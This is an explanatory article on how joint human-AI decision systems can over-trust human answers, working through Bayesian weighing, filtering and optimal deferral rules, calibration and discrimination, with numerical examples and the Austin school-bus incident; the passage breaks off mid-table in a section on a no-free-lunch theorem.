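# Over-trust in human collaborators: estimating the reliability of each human decision in joint human-AI decisions

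## Joint decisions and the problem of trusting a person too much

A joint decision combines a human answer and a machine prediction on the same case. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may read the same X-ray, and volunteers and a neural network have together sorted telescope images to find supernovae. Such a system over-trusts the person when it gives a human answer more weight than its chance of being correct justifies. This happens easily because many designs treat the person as equally reliable on every case, or as always right.

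On 12 January 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, relied on a person's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the events. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and state law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to do so. Its software sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, a person who advises the company's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

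The car had already stopped, so its own assessment of the scene had presumably favoured waiting, and one word from a person was enough to reverse that. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a company statement from the following month, describes such answers as advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Seven self-driving companies similarly told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cited the Austin case as grounds for doubt. Being able to reject advice helps only if the software can estimate when the advice is wrong. The case is a single event, though, and the US car safety regulator has since concentrated on the software. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), it opened a recall query into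 2,895 Waymo cars to learn whether a fix for passing school buses had failed.

The opposite error is to discard a correct human answer. The system would have made that error if the agent had replied "Yes" and the car had driven on anyway. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) argues that models that leave out the robot's trust in its partner imply either unconditional trust, which may harm performance and safety, or no trust, which means verifying every human action and slows the work down.

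### People who trust machines too much

Most discussion of trust between people and AI is about people's trust in AI, not the reverse. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to about 46% even among the very experienced readers. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems should stay aware of this bias and be able to override the machine (European Commission, *Article 14*). An override corrects a machine's error only when the person is right.

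In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) use the term artificial trust for a machine's trust in a human teammate, to distinguish it from a human's trust in a machine. Their concept covers both whether the person is willing to do a task and whether they can. In a joint decision, the person has usually answered already, so the system only has to estimate competence, and "trust" means the weight it gives the answer. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) warns that machines with the power to distrust people could, if wrongly used, harm individuals or undermine their autonomy.

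### The assumption of a perfect person

Over-trust is often built into a system's design. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, observe that systems with a human in the loop typically treat that person as an "oracle" whose answer should always override the model's. They studied models that first predict features a person can understand, such as a fracture or a lung lesion, and then derive a diagnosis from them. If a radiologist corrects a feature, the correction replaces the model's value. When the researchers simulated people who were unsure of some features, corrections helped significantly less, even at low levels of uncertainty. Training the models on uncertain labels recovered some of the lost benefit.

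Language models can also trust a person too much when that person has no override button. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed 1,273 medical exam cases in conversation with simulated patients. All six were markedly less accurate when the patient brought a biased belief to the consultation.

Other researchers knowingly assume a perfect person as a simplification. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) studies language models that pass hard questions to a human expert, and assumes the expert answers every question instantly and perfectly. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) takes every reviewer's label as correct so that reviewer error does not obscure the effects under study, and calls the extension to fallible reviewers straightforward. It may be straightforward once the error rates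 are known, but getting them is harder. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with people who audit AI outputs, notes that one human label per output is generally not enough to determine a model's true accuracy when the person's reliability is unknown. If a reviewer passes 80 of 100 outputs, the reviewer may be flawless and the model 80% accurate, or the model may be 90% accurate and the reviewer may have wrongly rejected 10 of its 90 good outputs. Both cases can produce the same labels, so telling them apart takes repeated labels, expert adjudication or further assumptions.

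The same difficulty affects any measurement of a person's accuracy, which requires a reference answer that researchers treat as true. In Austin, video of the bus provided this answer. In a clinic, it may be a later test result or a panel's verdict, and it can be wrong.

### Weighing, filtering and deferral

A system that has estimated how likely a human answer is to be correct can use that estimate in three ways. In weighing, it combines the human answer with the model's, often through Bayes' rule, and gives the human answer more weight when its estimated reliability is higher. In filtering, it discards a human answer whose estimated reliability falls below a threshold. In deferral, it chooses, case by case, whether the person or the model decides alone. Content moderation commonly uses deferral, with a model catching obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones.

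Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the best possible rule for deferral when every error costs the same. Let x stand for what the system can see of the case, h for the person's answer and y for the true answer. The system should hand the case to the person when

P(h = y | x) > max over k of P(y = k | x)

The person should decide when their chance of being right on similar cases is higher than the probability of the most likely answer, given the information available to the system. Real systems only approximate these two probabilities.

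The left-hand side is an estimate of decision-level reliability, the probability that this person's answer on this case is right. Person-level reliability is how often the person is right across many cases. A confusion matrix, which is a table of how often a person gives each answer for each true class, adds some detail to that average. For example, someone reading X-rays might catch 95 of 100 real fractures and also report a fracture in 20 of 100 healthy wrists, and a single accuracy figure would not show these two rates separately. But the rates in the table are still the same for a sharp image and a blurred one.

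For example, a clinician might be right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, while a model is right on 70% of both. If half the cases are easy and half are hard, the clinician is right on 75% overall.

| Who decides | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Model alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| System with only the clinician's 75% average | 95% | 55% | 75% |
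| System that can tell easy cases from hard | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The system with only the average compares the clinician's 75% with the model's 70% and follows the clinician every time. It over-trusts the clinician on every hard case, where the clinician's true reliability is 55%. The system that can tell the cases apart follows the clinician on the easy ones and the model on the hard ones.

The gain is a net figure, because switching to the model also discards some correct human answers. Suppose 200 of 400 patients are hard cases, and the clinician and the model err independently on them. Switching to the model for those cases corrects 63 of the clinician's 90 errors there, but gives 33 patients a wrong decision where the clinician's was right. Overall, correct decisions rise from 300 to 330.

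### Four terms for judging an estimate

Estimated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a system rates a thousand human answers as 80% likely to be correct, about 800 of them should be. Nalisnick and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to some grouping of the cases, and a coarse grouping makes it easy to achieve. In the clinician example, an estimate of 75% on every answer is perfectly calibrated over all cases but useless for deciding when not to rely on the clinician.

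The flat 75% estimate lacks discrimination, which is how well an estimate separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not its numbers are calibrated. An estimate has some discrimination if it is higher for the clinician's answers on easy cases than on hard ones. When the estimate is the person's own confidence, researchers also call this metacognitive sensitivity.

A system with good discrimination can still fail if it is poorly calibrated. Suppose it estimates the clinician's accuracy at 60% on easy cases and 51% on hard ones. The ordering is right, but both estimates are below the model's 70% accuracy, so a deferral system that relied on them would always follow the model. It would score 70%, worse than a system that always trusted the clinician.

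Even the true figures of 95% and 55% distinguish only between kinds of case, so they do not show which of the hard answers are wrong. An estimate that identified every error would raise the accuracy of the joint decision to 92.5%, again assuming independent errors, because the decision would fail only where the clinician and the model were both wrong.

Complementarity means that the joint decision is more accurate than either the person or the model alone. The example meets this definition because the joint decision is 82.5% accurate, while the clinician alone reaches 75% and the model alone 70%.

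Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, the human's answer gives no further information about the model's output. For example, among X-rays that show a fracture, the model would catch the same share of those the clinician missed as of those the clinician caught. Weighing often relies on this assumption because, as Nalisnick and colleagues explain, it allows a system to use one confusion matrix for a person instead of a separate one for every model output. The assumption is often doubtful. The clinician and the model may both miss faint fractures, and people's trust in AI also matters, because a person who sees the model's output before answering may partly repeat it. The 82.5% from deferral does not depend on the assumption, because deferral uses one answer per case and never multiplies the two together.

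### Where estimates can come from

None of this helps unless the system can get an estimate from somewhere. There are six main places to look.

- The person's past record, checked against reference answers, yields an average or a confusion matrix. It ages, because of drift: a change in a person's reliability over time, for example through fatigue or practice.
- Stated confidence comes from asking. In a set of bird photographs that Collins and colleagues used, annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the researchers had to decide what probability each word stood for. That choice affected how well the models performed. Nalisnick and colleagues add that people are typically not good at giving calibrated confidence.
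- Features of the case, such as a blurred image, can mark it as one on which people tend to err.
- Disagreement among people who answer the same case is a warning about each of their answers, at the cost of paying several people.
- Response time may carry information, if a slow answer reflects doubt.
- Brain signals, which sensors record while the person decides, may reveal uncertainty that the person does not report.

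Features of the case leave out human-only information, meaning facts about the case that the person can see and the system cannot. For example, a case that looks hard from the record may be easy for a doctor who has looked after the patient for years. Stated confidence, response time and brain signals are available only after the person has worked on the case. They can inform weighing and filtering, but they come too late for a deferral system meant to spare the person the work.

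Researchers have so far used little of this. In their conference review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) examined 50 works on AI systems that adapt to the people they work with. Only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or the way people relied on the AI. One in five is not a rate for the whole field, because the reviewers chose the 50 from 124 candidates to cover the range of mechanisms. Their category of uncertainty about the human also includes whether a person relies too much on the AI and how capable the person feels, so the number of works that estimate whether a particular answer is right may well be below 10. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode, which leaves the rest poorly placed to detect drift from one session to the next.

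## How an estimate of reliability changes the joint answer

Weighing, filtering and deferral all rest on the same piece of probability theory, and weighing makes the fullest use of it.

### The combination rule

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, worked out a rule for combining one person's answer with a classifier's probabilities. The person names a class, such as "dog", and states no confidence. The model assigns a probability to every class. Let h stand for the person's answer, m for the model's list of probabilities and y for the true class. Bayes' rule then gives

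P(y | h, m) ∝ P(h | y, m) × P(y | m)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The system computes the product for every class and then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so the results add up to 1.

The last factor, P(y | m), is the chance of each class given the model's output alone. If the model is calibrated, this is the probability it assigns. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues first correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to flatten or sharpen them all.

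The other factor, P(h | y, m), is the chance that the person would give this answer if y were true and the model had produced this output. This is where conditional independence enters: it lets m drop out, and P(h | y) remains, which is an entry in the person's confusion matrix. The rule becomes

P(y = j | h = i, m) = C(i, j) × m(j) / [sum over all classes k of C(i, k) × m(k)]

Here C(i, j) is how often the person answers i when the true class is j, and m(j) is the model's calibrated probability for class j. If the person and the model fail on the same cases, multiplying C(i, j) by m(j) counts their shared evidence twice.

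Kerrigan and colleagues used an image of a bear that one person mistook for a dog. The model gave "bear" a probability of 0.86, which calibration lowered to 0.78. The multiplication then lowered it to 0.74 and raised the probability of "dog", so the joint answer was right but slightly less certain than the model's.

With 16 classes, a full confusion matrix has 240 free entries. Kerrigan and colleagues make these easier to estimate by starting from a prior guess that the person is mostly right, and they report that ten labelled examples can be enough. Their simplest variant replaces the matrix with one number, the person's average accuracy.

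### One answer at two levels of reliability

That number, here called q, is enough to show how an estimate of reliability changes the joint answer. Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30, and the person says B.

If the system assumes the person is right 90% of the time, the product for B is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 and the product for A is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. Dividing B's product by the sum of the two gives B a probability of 0.27 / 0.34, or 0.79, so the joint answer is B.

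If this answer is only 60% reliable, perhaps because the image is blurred, the products are 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 for B and 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 for A. The probability of B is then 0.18 / 0.46, or 0.39, so the joint answer becomes A. The joint answer switches at q = 0.70, where both products equal 0.21. A system that always used the 90% average would still choose B, the person's answer, and report 79% confidence in it, although its real chance of being right was 39%.

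The formula uses how often the person gives the right answer for each true class, and overall accuracy can be a poor substitute when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are ill and a doctor calls every patient healthy. The doctor is right 90% of the time, but the answer carries no information. A confusion matrix leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because the doctor says "healthy" with probability 1 whether the patient is ill or not, so both classes are multiplied by 1. A system that used q = 0.90 instead would turn a model's 70% probability of illness into a 79% probability of health.

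Even a competent person's two possible answers may need different weights. An X-ray reader who catches 95 of 100 fractures, but reports a fracture in 20 of 100 healthy wrists, is 4.75 times as likely to say "fracture" when the wrist is broken as when it is healthy. The same reader is 16 times as likely to say "healthy" when the wrist is healthy as when it is broken. A "healthy" from this reader should therefore move the joint answer much further than a "fracture".

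### The human weight in log-odds

Odds make the same calculation simpler. The odds of B are its probability divided by the probability of A, so the model's 0.30 becomes odds of 3 to 7. A human answer of B with q = 0.90 multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.10, which is 9, and the result of 27 to 7 is again a probability of 0.79. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds of B = log(0.30/0.70) + log(q/(1 − q))

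The second term is the weight of the human answer. With natural logarithms, the model contributes −0.85, and the person has to outweigh that.

| Estimated reliability q | Weight of the human answer | Probability of B | Joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.89 | B |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.79 | B |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.39 | A |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.22 | A |

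With two classes, an answer from a person with q = 0.50 is no more informative than a coin toss, so its weight is zero and the model's probabilities don't change. Below 0.50 the weight is negative. If someone is right in only 40% of cases, their answer of "B" is evidence for A. With more classes, the weight reaches zero at a lower q. If there are K classes and the person's errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, an answer is uninformative only at q = 1/K.

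Nitzan and Paroush derived this weight in 1982 for groups of voters, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), and it is optimal when the voters are independent and their competence is known. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, where three students judge a suspect. One says "innocent" and is 76% sure, while the other two say "guilty" and are each 51% sure. A majority vote would convict, but the log-odds weights are 1.15 for the first student and 0.04 for each of the others, so the weighted vote acquits with 75% confidence.

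As q approaches 1, the weight grows without limit. Treating a person as an oracle therefore means that no model probability short of complete certainty can outweigh their answer. Errors in the estimate matter most when q is near 1. Raising q from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the weight, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40 and lets the person overrule a model that assigns 98% probability to a different answer.

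Fixed weights have another drawback in a team of two. When the members disagree on a two-class question, the one with the larger weight wins, so the team always follows the same member. Kerrigan and colleagues make this point about weighted majority votes. Their own rule avoids the problem because the model's probability varies from case to case, but the confusion matrix that represents the human is the same for every case.

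The clinician who is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones has an average of 75%, which corresponds to a fixed weight of 1.10. The appropriate weight is 2.94 on an easy case and 0.20 on a hard one, so the fixed weight is less than half what it should be on easy cases and more than five times what it should be on hard ones.

A system can use a different q in the formula for each case. Conditional independence and the model's calibration then have to hold within each group of cases that share an estimate. For example, if q is lower for blurred images, the system also needs an estimate of how often the model's "70%" predictions are correct on blurred images.

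*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a practical version of the sum. The method is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Each teammate's input for a case is their confidence, made positive if they chose the first option and negative otherwise. The fitted weight for each teammate reflects both their accuracy and their calibration, so the designers don't have to assume that a teammate who states 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

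### Filtering as a weight of zero

A filter sets the human weight to zero whenever q falls below a threshold. The joint answer is then the model's.

Filtering out human answers below a fixed reliability threshold discards information whenever the rejected answer is better than chance. The threshold stays the same however unsure the model is, so the filter can reject a human answer that is more reliable than the model's. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, the person's reliability on some group of cases is 0.65, and the model gives its preferred class a probability of only 0.55. The filter removes every human answer, and the system is right on 550 of 1,000 such cases. Weighing the two answers would select the person's each time, because 0.65 exceeds 0.55, and would be right on 650.

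Some of the loss from filtering does not show up in accuracy. When the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and a person with q = 0.60 also says A, weighing raises the probability to 0.78, while filtering ignores the person's answer and leaves it at 0.70. The answer is A either way, but a hospital that sends every case below 0.75 for a second opinion would send this one unnecessarily if it used filtering. Filtering also discards answers that are reliably wrong, which weighing could use as evidence by giving them a negative weight.

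Filtering has an advantage over weighting when the estimates are rough. If the system estimates q at 0.40 when the true figure is 0.60, weighting gives the human's answer a negative weight and moves the joint answer in the wrong direction, while a filter only falls back on the model. But if the system follows every answer that passes the filter outright, an answer with q = 0.80 will overrule a model that is 95% sure.

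### The optimal deferral rule

Under the optimal deferral rule, the person decides when their chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely class. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives this rule by comparing the model's chance of error with the person's. The model's chance of error is lowest when it predicts the most likely class, and is then 1 minus that class's probability. The person's is 1 minus their probability of being right. Choosing whichever is smaller on each case minimizes the total error.

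An older rule, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to a 1970 paper by Chow, has the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. Using that rule to hand cases to a person assumes that the person is equally reliable on all of them. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, examined the same rule in chains of two models, where a model that needs less computation passes uncertain cases to one that needs more. They showed that the first model's confidence is enough to decide which cases to pass on if the second model's error rate is constant. If the second model is a specialist, the rule can forward cases on which the specialist does worse than the first model. The mathematics is the same when a person takes the place of the second model, and forwarding those cases then means over-trusting the person.

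Jitkrittum and colleagues also include a penalty for consulting the second predictor, here the person. Asking the person is then worthwhile only if their advantage in reliability over the model exceeds that penalty.

A person's reliability can also change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the person's chance of being right vary with time and leaves the model's as it was. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy women. If the radiologists detected cancers equally well throughout, the factor by which a report of cancer raises the odds of cancer should be only about 0.6 times as large in the late morning as in the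 early morning.

### Before and after the human answer

Deferral is meant to spare the person work, so the component that chooses whether to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag call the rejector, has to act before the person answers. It therefore has to average over the answers the person might give and over any information the person has and the system lacks. Weighing happens after the person answers and uses the answer they gave.

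With only two classes and a person who is no worse than chance, weighing the person's answer leads to the same decisions as choosing whether to defer before seeing it, given the same information. In the example where the model gives A a probability of 0.70, weighing follows the person whenever q exceeds 0.70, and the deferral rule hands the case to the person under the same condition. The two methods can differ when there are more classes or when other useful information arrives with the answer.

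Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.50, B 0.40 and C 0.10, and a person is right 60% of the time whichever class is true, with errors split evenly between the other two. Under deferral, the person decides because 0.60 is higher than 0.50, and the decision is right 60% of the time. Weighing multiplies the model's probability for each class by the chance that the person would give their answer if that class were true, then picks the class with the highest product. The joint answer matches the person's when they say A or B. When they say C, the products are 0.10 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.06 for C, so the joint answer is A. Weighing is right 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the person alone and 50% for the model alone.

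Information that arrives with the person's answer, such as how firmly they give it, can make the joint answer more accurate. Suppose the person is right on 65% of a set of two-class cases and the model on 70%. Deferral leaves all of these cases to the model and scores 70%. Suppose also that the person answers half of the cases firmly and is right on 85% of those, but hesitates over the other half and is right on 45%. If the model is 70% accurate on both halves, a system that uses the person's firm answers and the model's answers for the rest scores 77.5%. This requires the person to work on every case.

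*PLACO* (2026), which combines several people's answers with a model's output, argues that deferral is not sufficient when people make mistakes and their time is expensive. But the optimal deferral rule already accounts for human mistakes, because it compares the person's chance of being right with the model's. The better argument for combining is that once a system has a human answer, it gains nothing by ignoring the model's.

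### How good the estimate has to be

So far we have assumed that the reliability estimates are correct. A real system has to estimate which cases are hard for the person, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

The clinician in the earlier example is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and the model is right on 70% of both. Half of the cases are easy. The system gives the cases it classifies as easy to the clinician and the rest to the model, and it classifies each case correctly with probability s.

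On easy cases, accuracy is 0.95s + 0.70(1 − s) = 0.70 + 0.25s. On hard cases it is 0.70s + 0.55(1 − s) = 0.55 + 0.15s. The joint score is the average of the two:

(1.25 + 0.4s) / 2

Always trusting the clinician scores 0.75. Using the estimate scores higher only if 1.25 + 0.4s > 1.5, that is, if s exceeds 0.625.

| Share of cases sorted correctly (s) | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
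| 50% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 62.5% | 85.6% | 64.4% | 75.0% |
| 75% | 88.8% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% |

An estimate can therefore be better than a coin toss and still lead to worse decisions than always trusting the clinician. This is because calling an easy case hard replaces a clinician who is 95% reliable with a model that is 70% reliable, a loss of 25 percentage points, while spotting a hard case gains only 15. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved more generally that each wrongly assigned case raises the expected error by the difference between the two predictors' chances of error, adjusted for any penalty for consulting the second one.

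When hard cases are rare, a reliability estimate has to be much more accurate to improve on the clinician's own answers, and even then the gain is small. If only one case in five is hard, the clinician alone is right on 87% of cases, and perfectly sorting easy cases from hard ones would raise that to 90%. The system has to sort about 87% of cases correctly to improve on the clinician at all, because there are four easy cases to misjudge for every hard one to catch.

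### The separate effects of calibration and discrimination

The break-even point of 62.5% applies to a system that acts on every "hard" label, which a calibrated system would not do. If s is 60%, then 60% of the cases labelled hard are hard and 40% are easy, so the clinician's reliability on that group is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 95% = 71%. That is above the model's 70%, so the system should ignore the label and keep following the clinician. The break-even point is 62.5% because the clinician's reliability on the labelled cases is then exactly 70%. Below that point, acting on the label does harm because the system treats the clinician's answers as 55% reliable when they are more than 70% reliable.

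Calibration keeps the system from making the joint answer worse, but the system needs discrimination to improve it. At s = 75%, the clinician is right on 65% of the cases labelled hard and 85% of the rest. The model is right on 70%, so the system can gain by switching to the model's answer on the cases labelled hard.

Poor calibration causes similar errors when a system weighs a person's answer against a model's. Suppose a person reports 90% confidence on a group of two-class cases but is right on only 70% of them. On one of these cases, the model gives class A a probability of 0.80 and the person chooses B. If the system takes the 90% at face value, it computes a 69% probability for B and chooses it. Using the person's actual accuracy of 70%, the probability of B is only 37%. Kerrigan and colleagues showed that the model's calibration also matters by keeping one model's answers fixed and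 varying only its confidence. The combination's error rate approached the person's as the model became underconfident, and approached the model's as the model became overconfident. A system can therefore over-trust a person even with an exact estimate of their reliability, if the model's probabilities are too cautious.

Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, calculated how much discrimination improves a group's accuracy when calibration is perfect. Suppose three independent members are each right on 70% of two-class questions. If every answer comes with the same 70% confidence, the best combination is right 78.4% of the time. With maximum discrimination, each member knows the answer to 40% of the questions for certain and guesses the rest, which is also 70% accuracy. The group then fails only when nobody knows and the guess is wrong, so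 it is right 89.2% of the time. For a team of two, such as one person and one model, the same formulas give 70% without discrimination and 82% with maximum discrimination, although each member's own accuracy is 70% in both cases.

A less accurate person can be the better partner for a model if their confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived this for the opposite arrangement, in which a person decides when to accept an AI's advice. They measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the roles reversed and the model fixed at 70% accuracy, their formula gives a joint accuracy of about 77% for a person who is right 75% of the time and has a discrimination of 0.64, and about 81% for a person who is right 70% of the time and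 has a discrimination of 0.86. These figures assume that the system can convert each level of confidence into a probability of being right.

That conversion is often the easier part. Li and Steyvers point out that recalibration can often repair stated confidence by fitting a curve from the confidence values to the observed accuracy. This requires past answers that can be checked against reference answers. Recalibration usually cannot repair discrimination, because rescaling a set of estimates leaves their order unchanged, so a system that lacks discrimination needs another signal.

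## What can and cannot be proved about joint decisions

People usually have some sense of how sure they are of an answer, but many of the rules described so far receive only the answer. Nalisnick and colleagues proved what a system loses when it doesn't receive the person's confidence. Their proofs assume a favourable case in which the person and the model are both calibrated, so the losses come from how the system combines their answers, not from poor judgement on either side.

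### What a single answer leaves out

In the proofs, knowledge is represented by how cases are grouped. The person sorts cases into groups, and within each group their private probability for each class matches how often that class occurs. The model does the same with its own groups, and finer groups mean more knowledge. The person answers by naming one class at random, in proportion to their private probabilities, so someone who thinks a fracture is 90% likely says "fracture" nine times out of ten.

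Suppose a radiologist can tell apart two equally common kinds of X-ray, one showing fractures 90% of the time and the other 60%. The model cannot tell them apart and gives every X-ray a 75% chance of showing a fracture. In 200 such X-rays, the radiologist says "fracture" 150 times, 90 times for the first kind and 60 times for the second. Of those 150 X-rays, 117 show a real fracture (81 + 36), so a system that has only the radiologist's answer and the model's output can do no better than report 78% for all of them. That is correct on average, but the radiologist put the chance at 90% for some and 60% for others. A radiologist who always named the likelier class would say "fracture" for all 200, which would also hide the difference.

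In symbols, let g = P(y | h, m) be the best possible combination of the human answer h and the model's output m, and let u be the group in which the person places the case. The combination preserves the person's calibration if

P(y | g, u) = P(y | g)

Anyone who knows the joint probability should learn nothing more from the person's group. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this fails when the person can give the same answer in two groups, the model's output is the same in both, and the true classes occur at different rates. The proof also requires that g still identify the model's output, which rules out cases where the differences cancel. The combination still preserves the model's calibration, because the system receives all of the model's probabilities but only a single answer from the person.

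A confusion matrix does not bring the missing information back, because it averages over all the person's groups.

A simulation with four groups for each partner gave a rough idea of the loss, measured as expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The best possible combination had an error of zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, its error was 0.090 when the two partners' information overlapped and 0.144 when it was independent. The error was smaller with overlap because the model's output then gave a clue to the person's group.

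Collecting several answers to the same case would recover some of the loss, since their frequencies reveal the person's probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest training the model to be calibrated within the person's groups. Both take more effort than asking people how sure they are, but neither requires people to report their confidence accurately.

### Double counting

The combination rule is valid only under conditional independence. Suppose the model gives class A a probability of 0.70, using all the information in the image. A person who is right on 80% of images, and who sees only the same image, also says A. The rule computes 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for A and 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 for B, so the combined probability of A is 0.56 / 0.62, or 0.90. The true probability is still 0.70, because 70% of all cases that look exactly like this one are A, and the person has no information that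 could show which.

The result is worse when the person says B, because the rule then gives B a probability of 0.63 and the joint answer becomes B, although B is right only 30% of the time. If the person says A for 70 of 100 such cases and B for the other 30, the joint answer is right on 49 + 9 = 58 of them, while the model alone would have been right on 70. The system uses the correct figure for the person's accuracy, 80%, but still over-trusts them, because their answer should get zero weight in these cases.

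Nalisnick and colleagues proved the general version. If a model already makes the best possible use of the information it shares with the person, and the person's answers are at all informative, the rule's probabilities are wrong. A better model therefore makes the problem more likely. A designer can avoid this by fitting the combination to past cases that include the human answer, the model's output and the truth, so that it learns to ignore the person where they add nothing. The problem also disappears if the person uses separate information, such as the patient's history, that is independent of the image given the true class.

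This predicts that the best-calibrated model will produce the best joint answer when the partners have separate information, but need not when both see the same thing. The first test used ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs that 145 people had sorted into 16 classes. Nalisnick and colleagues used temperature scaling to make one classifier more or less confident, then combined each version with one randomly drawn human answer per image. The best-calibrated version never produced the best joint predictor.

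The second test used HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, and replaced the human expert with trained classifiers. When the "expert" received only the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, the best-calibrated image model gave the best joint predictor. When the expert was a copy of the image model, joint accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated version, possibly because an extremely confident model outweighs the redundant second answer. An expert that received both the image and the patient data did best with the third-best-calibrated version. The pattern held when the researchers corrupted the experts' answers with random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis, with 55 of 56 comparisons coming out as predicted.

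Only the photographs involved real human answers, and both partners saw the same thing in that case. The evidence for the other half of the prediction, that separate information removes the problem, comes from simulated experts.

### What deferral cannot see

Deferral avoids double counting, but it demands a lot of the rejector, which sorts cases into groups and estimates the person's average reliability in each one. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, even if every average is exact, the rejector's choices are optimal only if no group contains both cases that the optimal rule would give to the person and cases that it would leave to the model (ignoring ties). They recommend giving the rejector the model's probabilities as an input, which splits the groups by the model's confidence. Most existing systems estimate the person's reliability from the features of the case alone.

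The finer a person's knowledge, the finer the rejector's groups may have to be. For a highly skilled person, the rejector may have to learn so much of what they know that it could nearly answer the cases itself.

No amount of training lets a rejector account for information that only the human has. It can only compare the human's and the model's average accuracy over cases that look the same to it, so it can't pick out the cases where that information determines which of them is more accurate. Suppose a doctor has known half of a group of patients for years and is right about 95% of them, but only 55% of the others. The two halves' records look the same to the system, and the model is right about 80% of each half. The doctor's average is 75%, so the best rejector gives every patient to the model and scores 80%. If the records showed which patients the doctor knew, the best rejector would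 give those patients to the doctor and the rest to the model, and would score 87.5%.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining the two answers suits such situations better than deferral. But combining alone would not raise accuracy in this example. A two-class rule that treats the doctor as 75% reliable for every patient will pick the answer of an 80% reliable model whenever the two disagree. The system also needs a record of which patients the doctor knows, which the doctor could easily provide.

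These results on deferral are proofs about calibrated partners, and Nalisnick and colleagues did not test them on human answers.

### Calibrated partners with a worse joint answer

Even if the person reports a probability and both partners are perfectly calibrated, a joint decision can be less accurate than either of them. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied rules that take calibrated probabilities from two or more partners and return a yes-or-no answer. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate partner in every possible setting. They proved that a rule can meet even this weak standard only by following the same partner every time, except when another partner is completely certain.

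For any other rule, such as "follow whoever is more confident", the proof constructs a set of cases on which that rule fails.

| Number of cases | Person's probability of "yes" | Model's probability of "yes" | Truth | Person | Model | Joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no | wrong | right | wrong |
| 27 | 0.9 | 1 | yes | right | right | right |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | yes | right | wrong | right |
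| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | no | right | wrong | wrong |
| 27 | 1 | 0.9 | yes | right | right | right |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | yes | wrong | right | right |

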